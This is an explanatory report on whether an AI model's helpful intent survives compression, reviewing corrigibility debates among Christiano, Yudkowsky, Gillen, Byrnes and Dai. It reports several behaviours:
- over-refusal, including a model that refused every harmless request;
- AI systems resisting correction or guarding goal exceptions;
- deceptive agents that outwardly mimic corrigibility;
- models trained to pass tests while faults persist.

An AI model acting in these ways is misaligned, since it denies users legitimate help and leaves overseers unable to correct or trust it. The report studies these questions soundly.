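# Is helpful intent simple, or is it robust? Description length, compressibility and stability in compressed AI systems

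## Background: the claim that a compressed AI keeps trying to help

Model compression turns a large neural network into one that needs less storage and computation. A neural network is essentially a long list of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the network does well on its training examples. Large language models have billions of weights. Engineers shrink such a model by deleting some of the weights, by storing each weight less precisely, or by training a smaller model to copy the larger one. They then usually measure how much ability the model has lost by checking whether it still passes the tests that the large one passed and how well it still predicts text.

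A compressed model will probably know less and reason worse than the original. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, also ask whether it will still be trying to help its users, if the original was. A hopeful answer grew out of the work of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who formerly ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI. On this view, trying to help is simple, and far simpler than being good at helping, so it should survive compression even if much of the model's skill is lost.

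### One round of amplification and distillation

The hope that a compressed AI will keep trying to help is tied to a training scheme called iterated amplification. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the scheme on small problems. To train a model, developers need a way to tell good answers from bad ones. The rules provide this for Go, and a person can provide it for labelling photographs. Nobody can provide it for setting economic policy, at least not quickly, and the scheme is meant to build a training signal for such tasks out of easier ones.

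Suppose Ana has a model that answers simple questions passably, and a town council asks whether to repair its old bridge or replace it, which is beyond the model. In the amplification step, Ana breaks the question into smaller ones, such as what the last inspection found, what each option would cost, and how many lorries cross in a day. She gives each one to a separate copy of the model, reads the answers, asks two more questions, and writes a recommendation. Ana and the copies are slow, but together they do better than a single copy could. In the distillation step, developers collect many questions along with the answers Ana's team reached, and train a model to go straight from question to answer, without Ana or the subquestions. The new model is fast, and Ana gets copies of it as her assistants for the next round, which starts with harder questions. OpenAI described the intended end point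 as a fully automated system that solves highly composite tasks, although nobody could supply a direct training signal for those tasks at the start.

In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, a second network learns to imitate how Ana splits questions and combines answers, so she doesn't have to work through every training question. The fast model never receives the subquestions, which are used only to produce its training data, and it may reach its answers by a quite different route. The experiments used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and a hand-written program stood in for the human. The models learned almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers. Learning how to split the problems took tens of thousands of examples, while training directly on the answers took tens of millions. This is decent evidence that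 models can become more competent this way, but it isn't evidence about their intent, because the problems didn't involve anyone's wishes.

The distillation step loses some of the ability of Ana's team. The team can spend an afternoon on one question and look up whatever it needs, while the fast model has a fixed number of weights and does a limited amount of computation for each word it writes. It cannot learn everything equally well, and Christiano and colleagues point out that the mix of training questions determines how the model allocates its capacity. Copying from a finite set of examples also leaves errors. Even *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique that does not seriously dispute this step, says it may introduce some noise. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable picture of his views, compares each round to two steps forward and one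 step back, since the distilled model is stronger than the copies Ana started with but much weaker than her whole team.

The length of the backward step varies. The safety organisation Redwood Research, in *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, observes that training on a stronger model's outputs can now cheaply reproduce most or all of its performance. A student model much smaller than its teacher has less room to do this. But what the student loses matters more here than the length of the step. Imitation training penalises the student for departing from the teacher's answers, and the penalty doesn't depend on the cause. Suppose Ana's team warned the council that the cheapest bid left out the foundations, and the student's answer omits the warning. The omission looks the same whether the student knows too little about bridges or is no longer aiming at what the council needs.

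### Trying to help, and managing to

Christiano distinguished these two failures in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). He defines an AI as aligned with a person, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition concerns the AI's motives and not its knowledge or ability, so better information about H would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. In his example, an assistant buys apples for H because it believes H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges. Christiano still calls the assistant aligned, because it was trying to do what H wanted.

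In this report, aligned intent is the disposition to try to do what the people in charge want, whether or not the attempt succeeds. A disposition is a stable tendency to act towards some end across many situations, so one helpful answer does not establish one. Competence is how well a system achieves what it tries to do, and researchers usually measure it by how accurately the system performs tasks or how well it predicts text.

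Two of Christiano's own caveats bear on compression. In the 2018 essay he remarks that the notion of alignment stops making sense at very low levels of ability, as it may when the assistant cannot recognise H or communicate with H. So the most anyone could claim is that intent survives the loss of much of the assistant's competence, but not all of it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the researcher Daniel Filan asked him whether neural networks really divide into beliefs and desires, as talk of intent suggests. Christiano answered that "intent" is a shorthand that is "probably not going to apply super cleanly" to real systems. He pictured a network with many fragments that one could read as beliefs and many that one could read as optimising for something, with no tidy set of either. If that picture is right, a compressed network could keep some of these fragments and lose others,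 rather than keeping or losing its intent as a whole.

### Where the claim comes from

The claim is that compressing an AI system will make it less competent but leave its helpful intent in place. The argument is that helpful intent is simple to describe, while competence consists of many details, and compression discards detail.

The closest published version of this claim is a passage in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* about corrigibility, which means openness to correction. The questioner worries that corrigibility might become distorted as one model trains the next. The reply attributes two intuitions to Christiano. The first is that corrigibility has "a simple core", which people should find easy to impart to a powerful AI. The second is that corrigibility is robust, because an agent that is somewhat corrigible wants to become more so. On this view, corrigibility is "most likely to improve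 over distillation rather than worsen". The short form of the claim relies only on simplicity.

The FAQ is also more cautious than the short form. It says that imitation may lose small details and produce a subtly misaligned model, and that most of the alignment guarantee comes from further training, in which the stronger system rewards the new model for approved conduct, audits its reasoning at random and punishes subversion harshly. According to the FAQ, Christiano also accepts that corrigibility may not be safely learnable, or may not be robust. Someone who expects compression alone to preserve intent, without this oversight, is therefore claiming more than the agenda did.

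Both intuitions go back to Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* (2017). He uses "corrigibility" broadly, for an AI that helps its users find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in effective control. He warns at the start that the essay rambles, and it contains several ideas that are easy to mistake for one.

Christiano argues that corrigible behaviour is easy to learn, because an AI does not need an accurate model of human preferences to predict that a person pressing the off button wants the machine to turn off, or that people do not want an AI to lie to them. Judging whether a described plan misleads somebody is also a relatively easy prediction problem, and certainly easier than thinking up the deception.

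The breadth of the target is another matter, and here the argument turns on what an agent does about its own errors. An agent with a slightly wrong picture of what its overseer wants can still know that the overseer would like the picture to improve. It will then welcome corrections, and build successors that get closer to the mark. Many different starting points lead to the same place, so that corrigibility marks out "a broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes". Christiano's image is a walk along the bottom of a ravine, as opposed to a balance beam. (Whether such self-correction holds up over many rounds is a question of its own.)

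Christiano hopes for an AI in which "probable perturbations or errors will be gracefully corrected". The word "probable" matters because he grants that some small changes, in the space of all possible minds, would make an agent stop trying to help. The designer's task is to make the likely changes harmless. Compression is one family of changes, and the essay doesn't address whether deleting a third of a network's weights would be harmless.

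None of these ideas implies the others, and *Corrigibility* contains the counterexamples. Christiano describes an agent that accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term values and finds deference useful for promoting them. A slight divergence in values would turn the two into adversaries and "totally break corrigibility". Until then, the agent might behave exactly like one that defers because its overseer wants it to, so its outward behaviour would be just as simple even though its deference is more fragile. In a postscript, Christiano also grants that if a system has to learn corrigible reasoning, that reasoning may be unreliable, and that learning it doesn't adequately protect against such failures. He therefore already allowed that a disposition could be easy to acquire and still break.

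In the essay, Christiano expects agents to become less likely to mispredict their overseer as they grow smarter. Compression makes them less smart, so this remark counts against the claim. He could reply that corrigibility needs only a vague understanding of people, so a model can lose a fair amount of it and stay corrigible. That seems reasonable for mild compression, but how much a model can lose remains unclear.

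Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field and generally far more pessimistic than Christiano, used a similar-sounding phrase. It appears in *Hard problem of corrigibility*, a page on Arbital, a reference site that hosted much of Yudkowsky's technical writing; Christiano took Yudkowsky to be its author. The hard problem is to build an agent that reasons about itself as its programmers would, as something incomplete and perhaps badly designed that an outside force is rightly trying to correct. According to the page, the problem is interesting because corrigibility may have a "relatively simple core or central principle". This means simple compared with human values, which would take enormous detail to describe in full. The core of corrigibility might be the same if aliens were building the AI, or if one AI were building another.

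This did not reassure Yudkowsky about robustness. The same page warns that relying on a trained-in version of the principle would be "unnerving", even if the training took only a manageable amount of data. An AI might seem corrigible while it is weaker than people, then behave in extreme ways once it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the principle. Arbital recommends many particular safeguards, such as a suspend button that the AI has no wish to remove, with the central principle as a second line of defence. The worry about extreme behaviour concerns systems that gain ability, whereas compression reduces ability.

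Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether training can produce corrigibility, as well as about how far to trust the result. Responding to Christiano's agenda, Yudkowsky argued that corrigibility probably has a core simpler than human values as a whole, but that training on examples labelled by people is very unlikely to reproduce it. He thinks deference conflicts with almost any detailed way of thinking, so a mind tends to reason its way out of deference as it becomes more capable. Christiano expects corrigible behaviour to be fairly easy to learn.

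Christiano and Yudkowsky also do not mean quite the same thing by simplicity. In his postscript, Christiano translates Yudkowsky's "simple core" into his own intuition that corrigible behaviour is "easy to learn in some non-anthropomorphic sense". But he doubts that anyone will be able to specify corrigibility in a way that is both simple and useful in an algorithm, and he puts the odds at perhaps 50–50 that there is a clean concept that people could state in advance and that would matter to the analysis of AI systems. His translation replaces having a short description with being easy to learn, which is a different property. A child learns to recognise a cat from a few examples, though no one has written a short definition that picks out cats.

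The debate has continued since then and remains unsettled. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) defines corrigibility more narrowly, as a property of goals that permit changes requested through designated channels, and offers a way to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible version without loss of performance. According to the paper, the earlier literature had no goals that were both corrigible and competitive. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues against Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares about how exact an AI's motives must be. Carlsmith accepts that even minor flaws are dangerous in a system that pursues long-term goals with extreme force, but replies that developers need not build such systems.

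### The vocabulary of compression

Pruning removes weights, or whole units, from a trained network. Removing parts that are rarely used leaves nearly all of the network's behavior unchanged, but alters any behavior that depended on them.

Quantization keeps all the weights but rounds each one so that it can be stored with fewer bits. Similarly, if a shop rounds every price to the nearest dollar, the total for a full basket comes out about right, but a forty-cent item becomes free.

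Distillation, as in Ana's case, trains a student model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a teacher model. The student is like an apprentice who learns to write business letters by copying a hundred of the master's, without ever hearing why the master wrote them that way.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a further and usually narrower set of examples. A British driver who moves to France and practises driving on the right for a week does something similar, changing one habit while keeping most of what they knew about driving. Developers often fine-tune a model after compression to repair the damage, though fine-tuning need not make a model smaller. It changes the weights in a chosen direction rather than a random one.

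Description length is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces a behaviour to a stated standard. For example, a chessboard's pattern can be described briefly as "eight by eight, alternating dark and light", while a page of lottery results has no description much shorter than the page itself.

The compressibility of a particular trained network is how far someone can reduce its stored weights before measured performance falls by a set amount. Something with a short description may still compress poorly. A grainy photograph of a chessboard makes a large file if the software must preserve the grain, even though the board itself is easy to describe. Similarly, a network could store a simple disposition in a form that takes up a lot of space.

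Noise stability is how large a random change to the weights a behaviour can withstand. Careless measuring is more likely to ruin a soufflé than a stew, and this has little to do with which recipe is longer. Similarly, anyone who infers that helpful intent will survive compression because its description is short also needs a reason to think that it has high noise stability.

### What experiments measure in place of intent

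Experimenters cannot directly measure what a model is trying to do, so they measure proxies, such as whether it declines harmful requests, how often its answers show social bias, and what it chooses in written scenarios where someone could be harmed. The most common proxy is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. It is easy to measure and plainly related to good intent, since an assistant that means well will not help a stranger build a bomb. But the refusal rate tracks intent less closely than it seems to, and some of the mismatch appears when models are compressed.

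A model can refuse every unsafe request and still be useless. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), one existing safety technique reduced a model's unsafe answers from 22.8% to zero, but the model also refused every harmless request in the test. Judged by its refusal rate alone, it would count as the best-behaved model in the study.

Models can also refuse out of something like reflex. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) catalogued refusals and found that 72% of the 144 GPT-4o gave without explanation were the same one-sentence apology. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separated the stock apology in safety-training examples from the reasons that follow it. A Llama model with 8 billion weights, trained on both parts, refused harmful requests but also harmless ones that sounded harmful. When trained on the reasons alone, it refused the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones. The stock apologies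 had apparently taught the model to react to alarming words. Such a habit might well survive heavy compression, because a fixed sentence and a list of trigger words take up little room, but its survival would be almost no evidence about whether an intention to help had survived too.

A model's failure to understand a request can also be mistaken for good intent, which is the most awkward problem for studies of small models. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) includes an audit of 200 answers in Chinese and Hindi that an automatic judge had marked as not harmful. The answers came from four models with between 3 and 14 billion weights. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model deflected to a language issue or failed to produce a usable answer. Among larger models, genuine refusal was the biggest category in every language tested.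 A compressed model that has become worse at a language could therefore score as safer than the original only because it is less able to do harm.

A model's failure to refuse does not prove bad intent either. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts refusals that cite harmful intent separately from statements that the model is unable to do the task, and cautions that the absence of an explicit refusal does not prove willingness to comply. Christiano's example of the assistant with the apples supports the same point by considering competence. A well-meaning model that fails to see that a request is dangerous will carry it out, and a refusal test will record this as bad conduct even though the cause was ignorance.

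These ambiguities make changes after compression hard to interpret. Earlier work reviewed in *Silent Alarm* (2026) found that quantization, which rounds off a model's weights, sometimes weakens the model's tendency to refuse and sometimes strengthens it. A stronger tendency to refuse doesn't show that quantization made the model kinder. Averages can also hide changes in individual responses. In a study summarised in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026), Hua and colleagues tested 50 quantized models for social bias and found that up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased. The overall bias scores moved by less than two per cent because the flips largely cancelled out. The flips matter more than the average when assessing a disposition, because a disposition is supposed to be stable across situations.

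Better tests measure more than the refusal rate. Harmless requests that sound dangerous show whether the model still helps when it should. A comprehension check shows whether it understood what it was refusing. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, for example, asked models to summarise the harmful goal in English and label its intent. If a model can state the danger, declines for that reason, and readily answers a similar harmless question, that is fairly good evidence that it is trying to help, at least in the situations tested.

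## What the claim requires, in one round and over many

Even with a perfect test of intent, Ana would learn only about the model she tested. To predict how the next compressed model will behave, she needs to know which conditions must hold for intent to survive compression. There are several, and they require different properties.

### Four conditions for a single round

Suppose Ana's team really was trying to give the town council what it needed, and developers now train a small model on the team's answers.

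The small model must be able to represent the disposition. Its capacity is limited, so the disposition needs a short description, or at least one that is short for a network that already encodes English and some information about people. The network must also be able to carry out that description within the fixed amount of computation it does for each word. A few lines of code can compute the billionth digit of pi, but running them takes more computation than that.

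Training must then select this disposition over its rivals. An assistant that wants to help the council would give the same answers as Ana's team, and so would one that wants high marks from whoever reads them. The training examples contain only the answers, so the helpful disposition wins only if it is easier for the network to build than its rivals or scores better on some of the examples. A short description helps only if no rival has a shorter one.

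The claim also requires that a student without room to learn everything keep the disposition and give up some competence instead. Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how far the student's answers are from the teacher's. An ideal learner with too little room would use it for whatever lowers the loss most per bit, and real training does something roughly similar. So the disposition needs to lower the loss a lot for each bit it occupies. A short description keeps the number of bits down, but if the disposition changes the answer to only one training question in a hundred thousand, it lowers the loss by almost nothing. The student would then lower the loss more by using those bits to learn something else, such as how to spell the names of the council's suppliers.

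The disposition must also survive later changes to the weights. Somebody will probably quantize the finished model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and the council may fine-tune it on old correspondence. The disposition has to be stable under the particular change made. It might survive any rounding an engineer is likely to apply and still disappear after an afternoon of fine-tuning, which pushes the weights in a chosen direction.

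The short form of the claim relies on simplicity, which helps most with representation and somewhat with selection and the competition for space. Simplicity does little for stability and may even reduce it. A sentence with a wrong letter is usually still readable because it contains more information than it needs, whereas one wrong digit in a telephone number sends the call to a stranger. Similarly, a network that stored a disposition in the fewest possible bits would have no spare copy if rounding damaged one of them.

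None of the other properties is enough on its own either. The disposition that earns the best score might be too large for the student, as a detailed model of every councillor's wishes could be. A disposition that reduces loss a great deal per bit will be given capacity in the student, but fine-tuning can still remove it. Stability preserves whatever disposition training selected, including a bad one. A model that has learned to produce answers its graders like, for example, may keep doing so through every later round of compression.

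An intention to help affects nearly every answer an assistant gives, so it should save loss on nearly every example, and many parts of the network should come to depend on it. A defender of the claim could therefore reasonably argue that these properties tend to occur together in helpfulness, which makes it look safer than a rule about some rare emergency. But on ordinary questions the helpful assistant and the one that wants high marks give the same answers, so most of the loss saved is due to what they have in common. The difference between them matters only on the occasional question where the helpful answer would get a poor mark, and those questions may be too rare to justify the space it takes up.

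### Comparing the loss of intent with the loss of competence

The claim is usually that intent survives compression better than competence does. Testing this means comparing two retention curves, each showing how much of a score remains as compression increases. The curves can only be ranked if they share a scale, and no natural scale measures both helpful intent and competence, such as knowledge of bridges.

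Suppose a model answers 80% of exam questions correctly and declines 98% of harmful requests, and compression reduces these figures to 60% and 90%. Assume for the moment that refusals are a fair measure of intent. Suppose also that the exam offers four options per question, so guessing scores 25%, and that the model declined 85% of the harmful requests before any safety training.

| Scale | Competence (80% to 60%) | Intent (98% to 90%) | Which held up better |
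|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points lost | 20 | 8 | Intent |
| Share of the original score kept | 75% | 92% | Intent |
| Growth in failures | Doubled | Five times as many | Competence |
| Share kept above the starting floor | 64% | 38% | Competence |

All four rows describe the same model. Someone who runs a public service would probably care most about failures, since a million harmful requests would now produce 100,000 of them, up from 20,000. The last row shows what safety training added and how much of it is left.

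The choice of test questions matters as much as the choice of scale. A request for bomb-making instructions is easy to recognise as harmful, and a badly damaged model may still decline it. A landlord's request for a cheerful letter that avoids mentioning the mould is harder to recognise. Intent will therefore look robust if the experimenter pairs easy requests with a hard exam, and fragile if the requests are subtle and the exam is easy. The curves may also cross, with intent ahead under mild compression and behind under severe compression, so a result at one level of compression may not hold at another.

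Developers can avoid much of this with a narrower test. They can decide how competent a compressed model must be to be worth using, compress the model until it is only just that competent, and then check whether its intent still meets a standard they set beforehand. This doesn't require measuring intent and competence on a common scale. It also doesn't show whether intent survives compression better than competence, but that is probably no great loss, because developers need to know whether the model is still trying to help, and they can't learn that by comparing its intent with an exam score.

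### The arithmetic of repeated rounds

Iterated amplification distils a model repeatedly, so small losses add up. Suppose each round has a 95% chance of leaving intent intact, the rounds are independent, and intent is never restored once lost. The chance that intent is still intact falls below one half at the fourteenth round and is about 36% after 20 rounds (0.95^20). For a 90% chance after 20 rounds, each round would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time. So even if an experiment found intent intact in 19 out of 20 compressed models, intent would probably not survive 20 rounds at that rate.

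Repair changes the picture. Suppose that in each round 5% of the intact systems become corrupted, while half of the corrupted ones recover. If *p* is the share of systems that are intact in one round, the share in the next is 0.95*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*). This settles where the losses equal the recoveries, that is, where 0.05*p* = 0.5(1 − *p*), which gives

*p* = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 91%.

The share of uncorrupted systems reaches its long-run level within about four rounds and stays there. It would reach the same level even if every system started out corrupted. If only a tenth of the corrupted systems recovered each round, the share would settle at 67% rather than fall towards zero.

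All this assumes that a corrupted system can still be repaired. Suppose instead that one corruption in ten also makes repair impossible, perhaps because the system now resists correction or because tests no longer detect the fault. The intact share then keeps falling, to 84% after 20 rounds and 58% after 100. Over the first 20 rounds, this case would be hard to tell from the one that levels off at 91%. In the long run, the rare corruptions that block repair matter more than the common, repairable ones.

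### Christiano's argument for self-repair

Christiano's *Corrigibility* gives a reason to expect distorted goals to be repaired. An agent that builds another agent ordinarily passes on its own goals. If those goals are a distorted version of what its overseer wants, its successor inherits the distortion and may add another, so distortions can accumulate over many rounds. Christiano argues that corrigible agents would instead aim each successor at what the overseer wants.

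Christiano applies this to amplification. A team of many copies may gradually come to value things that none of its members did. He expects the team to notice and manage this drift, unless it becomes large enough to destroy the team's corrigibility. If he is right, we can treat the loss of corrigibility as a discrete event and stop worrying about every slight distortion. The arithmetic above relied on this when it counted each system as either intact or corrupted. Christiano calls his argument "not at all formal".

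Christiano's argument applies less directly to compression, because it concerns an agent that decides what its successor should be like. No agent decides this when an engineer rounds off a network's weights. In distillation, the student learns from the teacher's answers without consulting the overseer, so errors can accumulate from one copy to the next. Any repair would have to come afterwards, either because the damaged model asks for help or because people and other models check it. The argument is therefore a reason to hope that many corrupted systems recover, but not a reason to think that few become corrupted.

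Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives people a larger part in the repair. In *0. CAST* (2024), he proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, and argues that this goal is nearly unique in being useful without giving the AI a reason to protect it from change. An AI that is almost corrigible should help its creators make it fully corrigible. Unlike Christiano, Harms doesn't expect corrigibility to appear by itself in a system trained to satisfy people's immediate preferences.

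Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, treat the attractor as a hypothesis and propose experiments to test it, but report no results. They would train models ranging from 7 billion to more than 70 billion weights and see whether corrigibility lasts as the models become more capable. They are optimistic because they hypothesize that corrigibility's "conceptual simplicity makes it a robust property". The compression claim makes the same inference from simplicity to robustness. But the experiments would study models as they grow, so even a success would not show what happens when a model shrinks.

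An agent can also accept correction without ensuring that its successors do. Nayebi (2026) requires a safe agent not to stop people from pressing its shutdown button, and separately requires any successor or sub-agent it builds to respect shutdown commands. A test of whether a compressed model accepts correction would therefore not show whether its successors would, which is the part of corrigibility the basin argument depends on most.

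### Gillen's objection: repair stops when the visible faults are gone

Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) is the most detailed attack on the idea. Gillen, a former researcher at the same institute as Harms, compares the developers of a corrigible AI to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake. The builders will soon find and fix the leaks, but the ship must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and no lake test produces those stresses. They need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake, and Gillen thinks AI developers have very little of the equivalent theory.

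He thinks training makes this worse. When a model misbehaves in a test, the easiest remedy is to add examples of the misbehaviour and train against them. The misbehaviour stops, but nobody can tell whether its cause is gone or the model has only learned to pass the test. If the cause remains, the developers have also lost the evidence of it. He says the process of finding and fixing faults "runs out of fuel", meaning that it ends once the detectable problems are gone, while the dangerous ones remain.

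Christiano's corrigible AI should point out the remaining faults. Gillen doubts that it could, because the AI is mostly in the same position as its developers. People often don't know they have a desire until they can act on it, or that they would reject one of their habits if they examined it carefully. Similarly, an AI might sincerely report that it has found nothing wrong even though faults remain.

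One commenter on Gillen's post asked why an AI couldn't notice a change in itself as it began and warn people before it took hold. Gillen agreed that this could happen, although most of the cases he could think of were more sudden. The commenter pointed out that people often lose their religion in stages, with suspicions long before the final break. Gillen called this a decent analogy, with the developers as the pastor who tries to stop the process, and agreed that the pastor sometimes succeeds. Another commenter argued that a more capable AI would take over more of the repair work. Gillen answered that the important faults are those the AI would still endorse after reflection, not those it would willingly correct.

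He also accepts a more modest argument for continuing, that each fault caught slightly improves the odds, but he expects the benefit to level off quickly and thinks the approach is nearly certain to fail eventually. He bases this estimate on imagining designs that would pass every test and go wrong later, and he admits that people who set out to imagine faults may imagine too many. After talking with him, Harms came to agree that the process would probably stop yielding benefits early, but Harms still thinks corrigibility is the best target available.

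Gillen has in mind an AI that has run large research projects and redesigned itself along the way. A newly compressed model has done neither, but the part of his argument about repair still applies. Developers who find that compression has lowered a refusal score will usually retrain the model until the score recovers. Some corrupted models will then pass the test while still corrupted, and these become the irreparable cases that slowly reduce the share of intact models.

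### Byrnes's objection: too many ways to drift

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works on brain-like AI, has argued that for corrigibility to be an attractor, far too many things must be true at once. An AI's algorithm can change along perhaps a million dimensions, and something must pull the system back when it drifts along any one of them. If each dimension had a 99.999% chance of having such a pull, independently of the others, the chance that all of them had one would be about 1 in 22,000.

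Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the same argument could be made against 1 + 1 = 2, since it requires that 1 + 1 isn't 3, isn't 4, and so on. A single proof covers all of these cases, and a single reason might cover all the dimensions, namely that a corrigible agent wants to remain corrigible and understands what it is doing. Most ways of handling a drinking glass would break it, but people have unbroken glasses because they choose how to handle them. Another participant noted that the reasoning would also rule out valleys, since the ground at the bottom has to rise in infinitely many directions, yet valleys exist because the slopes in those directions have a common cause.

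Byrnes accepted that a common reason would be enough, but doubted that anyone had found one. Training reliably improves whatever is measured, but nobody can yet measure corrigibility, because a corrigible agent and a deceptive one can take the same actions. An AI would therefore have to preserve its corrigibility by monitoring itself, and everything it learns may alter the part of it that does the monitoring. He imagined an AI that studies its supervisor so closely that it comes to care about her best friend too. It resolves to obey her unless she tries to hurt that friend. Even if she never does, the AI now has a reason to resist anyone who tries to remove this exception.

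Shah thought this was a problem for any goal, and expected agents to get better at keeping their goals as they became more intelligent. A toddler surrounded by buttons that scramble its brain is in trouble, but an adult who knows what they do can leave them alone. Byrnes replied that an AI might become dangerous before it became that careful.

Shah's argument is the more convincing one for capable agents that choose their own changes, but it doesn't help much with compression. Pruning and rounding change a great many weights at once, and the agent chooses none of the changes, so the example of the glasses doesn't apply. Compression also makes the agent less capable, so the adult becomes a little more like the toddler. Even *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, which defends a basin of this kind, limits it to a sufficiently capable agent, one that can work out for itself that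 it needs to learn what people value. If self-repair takes a certain amount of intelligence, a heavily compressed model could lose both its intent and its ability to recover it in the same round.

Byrnes returned to the subject in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). He has never expected iterated amplification to work well, but he wants to save the idea of an agent that acts only as its overseer would approve. In his example, Alex is proud of being honest because he admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could win Hugh's approval by tricking him into thinking that Alex is honest. He rejects the plan because he judges it by how he imagines Hugh reacting, and the Hugh he imagines is appalled as soon as Alex thinks of it. An AI that judged its plans this way would have a reason not to deceive its overseer.

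A commenter asked what would correct Alex if the imagined Hugh came to approve of the wrong things. Byrnes replied that he had no plan for alignment yet and was only trying to understand how such motives work. Gillen had already listed imagined overseers among his hidden faults, because a crude overseer is easy to fool with excuses. Compression could plausibly make the imagined overseer cruder, but it would also make the model worse at inventing excuses.

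### Dai's objection: the overseer may be wrong

Wei Dai's *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) raises a different difficulty. Christiano's agents are drawn towards what the overseer wants, but overseers may be mistaken about what they value. They may also dislike hearing arguments against their moral beliefs or surround themselves with advisers who agree with them. The overseer and the AI then form a larger agent with distorted values, which also needs correcting. Dai concludes that corrigibility is safe only if there is also a broad basin of attraction around human values. If there is, other approaches could rely on it just as well, and corrigibility loses much of its advantage over them.

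One commenter suggested that this basin may be wide in some directions and narrow in others, so that a careful enough civilisation would stay inside it. Dai asked how likely such care was when, by a generous estimate, three people were working full-time on the relevant questions. Another commenter thought corrigibility was meant to avoid locking in mistaken values. Dai answered that a corrigible AI still had a very high risk of locking them in, because its overseer may have bad preferences about how values should change. He thought some ways of having an AI learn human values directly might be less risky, since people could examine what it had learned and notice the problem.

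Dai disputes how much good it would do for helpful intent to survive compression, but his objection doesn't challenge the compression claim itself. A model could keep trying to do what the people in charge want through 20 rounds of distillation, even if they wanted something terrible.

### Two meanings of "basin"

Researchers who study neural networks also talk about basins, so it is easy to mistake evidence about one kind of basin for evidence about the other. A basin of attraction, in Christiano's sense, is a set of starting dispositions from which successive agents correct themselves towards the intended disposition. A weight-space basin is a region around a trained network's weights where some behaviour hardly changes. Experimenters can measure its width by adding noise to the weights until the behaviour breaks down.

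A network in a weight-space basin can tolerate small changes to its weights, but the basin does not reverse those changes, and a few more can move the weights out of it. Further training can move the weights back towards good performance on the training examples, but rounding and pruning do not. In a basin of attraction, agents and people pull the system back by noticing errors and correcting them.

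Distance also means something different in each. Harms has pointed out that two minds may be close in how corrigible they are and far apart in their weights, or the other way round. An agent might want to be corrected but depend on a few sensitive weights, so that rounding them once removes both its good intent and its wish to have that intent restored. Another agent might guard its own goals against every correction and sit in the middle of a very wide region of weight space where those goals stay the same, so they would survive compression.

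## Description length: how few bits specify helpful intent

To call helpful intent simple is to claim that it has a short description. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov defined this kind of length precisely in 1965, and Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the definition independently. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because one line of code can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because the program would have to contain nearly the whole record.

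Description length depends on the programming language, but the difference between languages is bounded. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another by using an interpreter, which is itself a program of fixed length. If the interpreter takes 20,000 bits, changing the language adds at most about 20,000 bits to the complexity of any string. That is negligible for a string whose complexity is billions of bits, but it may exceed the entire description length of helpful intent. Someone could design a language with a single symbol for "try to do what the people in charge want", or one with a single symbol for "try to look helpful". So saying that an intention takes 200 bits is meaningless without specifying the language, and a gap of a few hundred bits between two intentions may reverse when the language changes.

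No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Suppose a program of a million bits could. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a billion bits. But that program would itself describe the string in far fewer than a billion bits, which is a contradiction. (If the original program were longer, the same argument would work with a higher threshold.) People can still find a program that works and conclude that the complexity is no greater than its length. To show that nothing shorter works, they would have to rule out every shorter program, including those that are still running and may yet stop with the right answer. One short program is therefore enough to show that a disposition is simple, but failing to find one after a long search is only weak evidence that it is complex.

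### From strings to tasks

A disposition covers any number of situations, and an assistant can have it to a satisfactory degree without doing the ideal thing every time. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, adapted Kolmogorov's definition to allow for both. (The hypothesis in the title is that a language model learns nearly everything it knows in its first stage of training, and that later stages only bring it out.) In their framework, a task *T* consists of a set of inputs with the probability of each, a set of possible outputs, and a rule for scoring an output. The complexity of the task at a standard δ is

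*C*(*T* at δ) = the length of the shortest program whose average score on *T* is at least δ.

A program that solves 90% of school arithmetic problems from scratch is presumably very long, since it has to cope with English as well as arithmetic. It can be much shorter if it may consult a trained language model. Writing θ for the model's weights, the conditional complexity is

*C*(*T* at δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ when it can use θ for free,

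and the information that the model holds about the task is what it saves:

*I*(*T* at δ; θ) = *C*(*T* at δ) − *C*(*T* at δ | θ).

Access to a trained model whose bits are not counted never lengthens the shortest program for a task, because the program can ignore the model. It shortens that program by at most the number of bits needed to write out the model, give or take a constant. Requiring better performance never makes the shortest program shorter. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could put an upper bound on the conditional complexity, which is the length of the shortest program given the model, but not on the information the model holds about the task. Bounding that information would require a short program that does arithmetic without a trained model, and such programs are hard to find.

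### How few bits adapt a model

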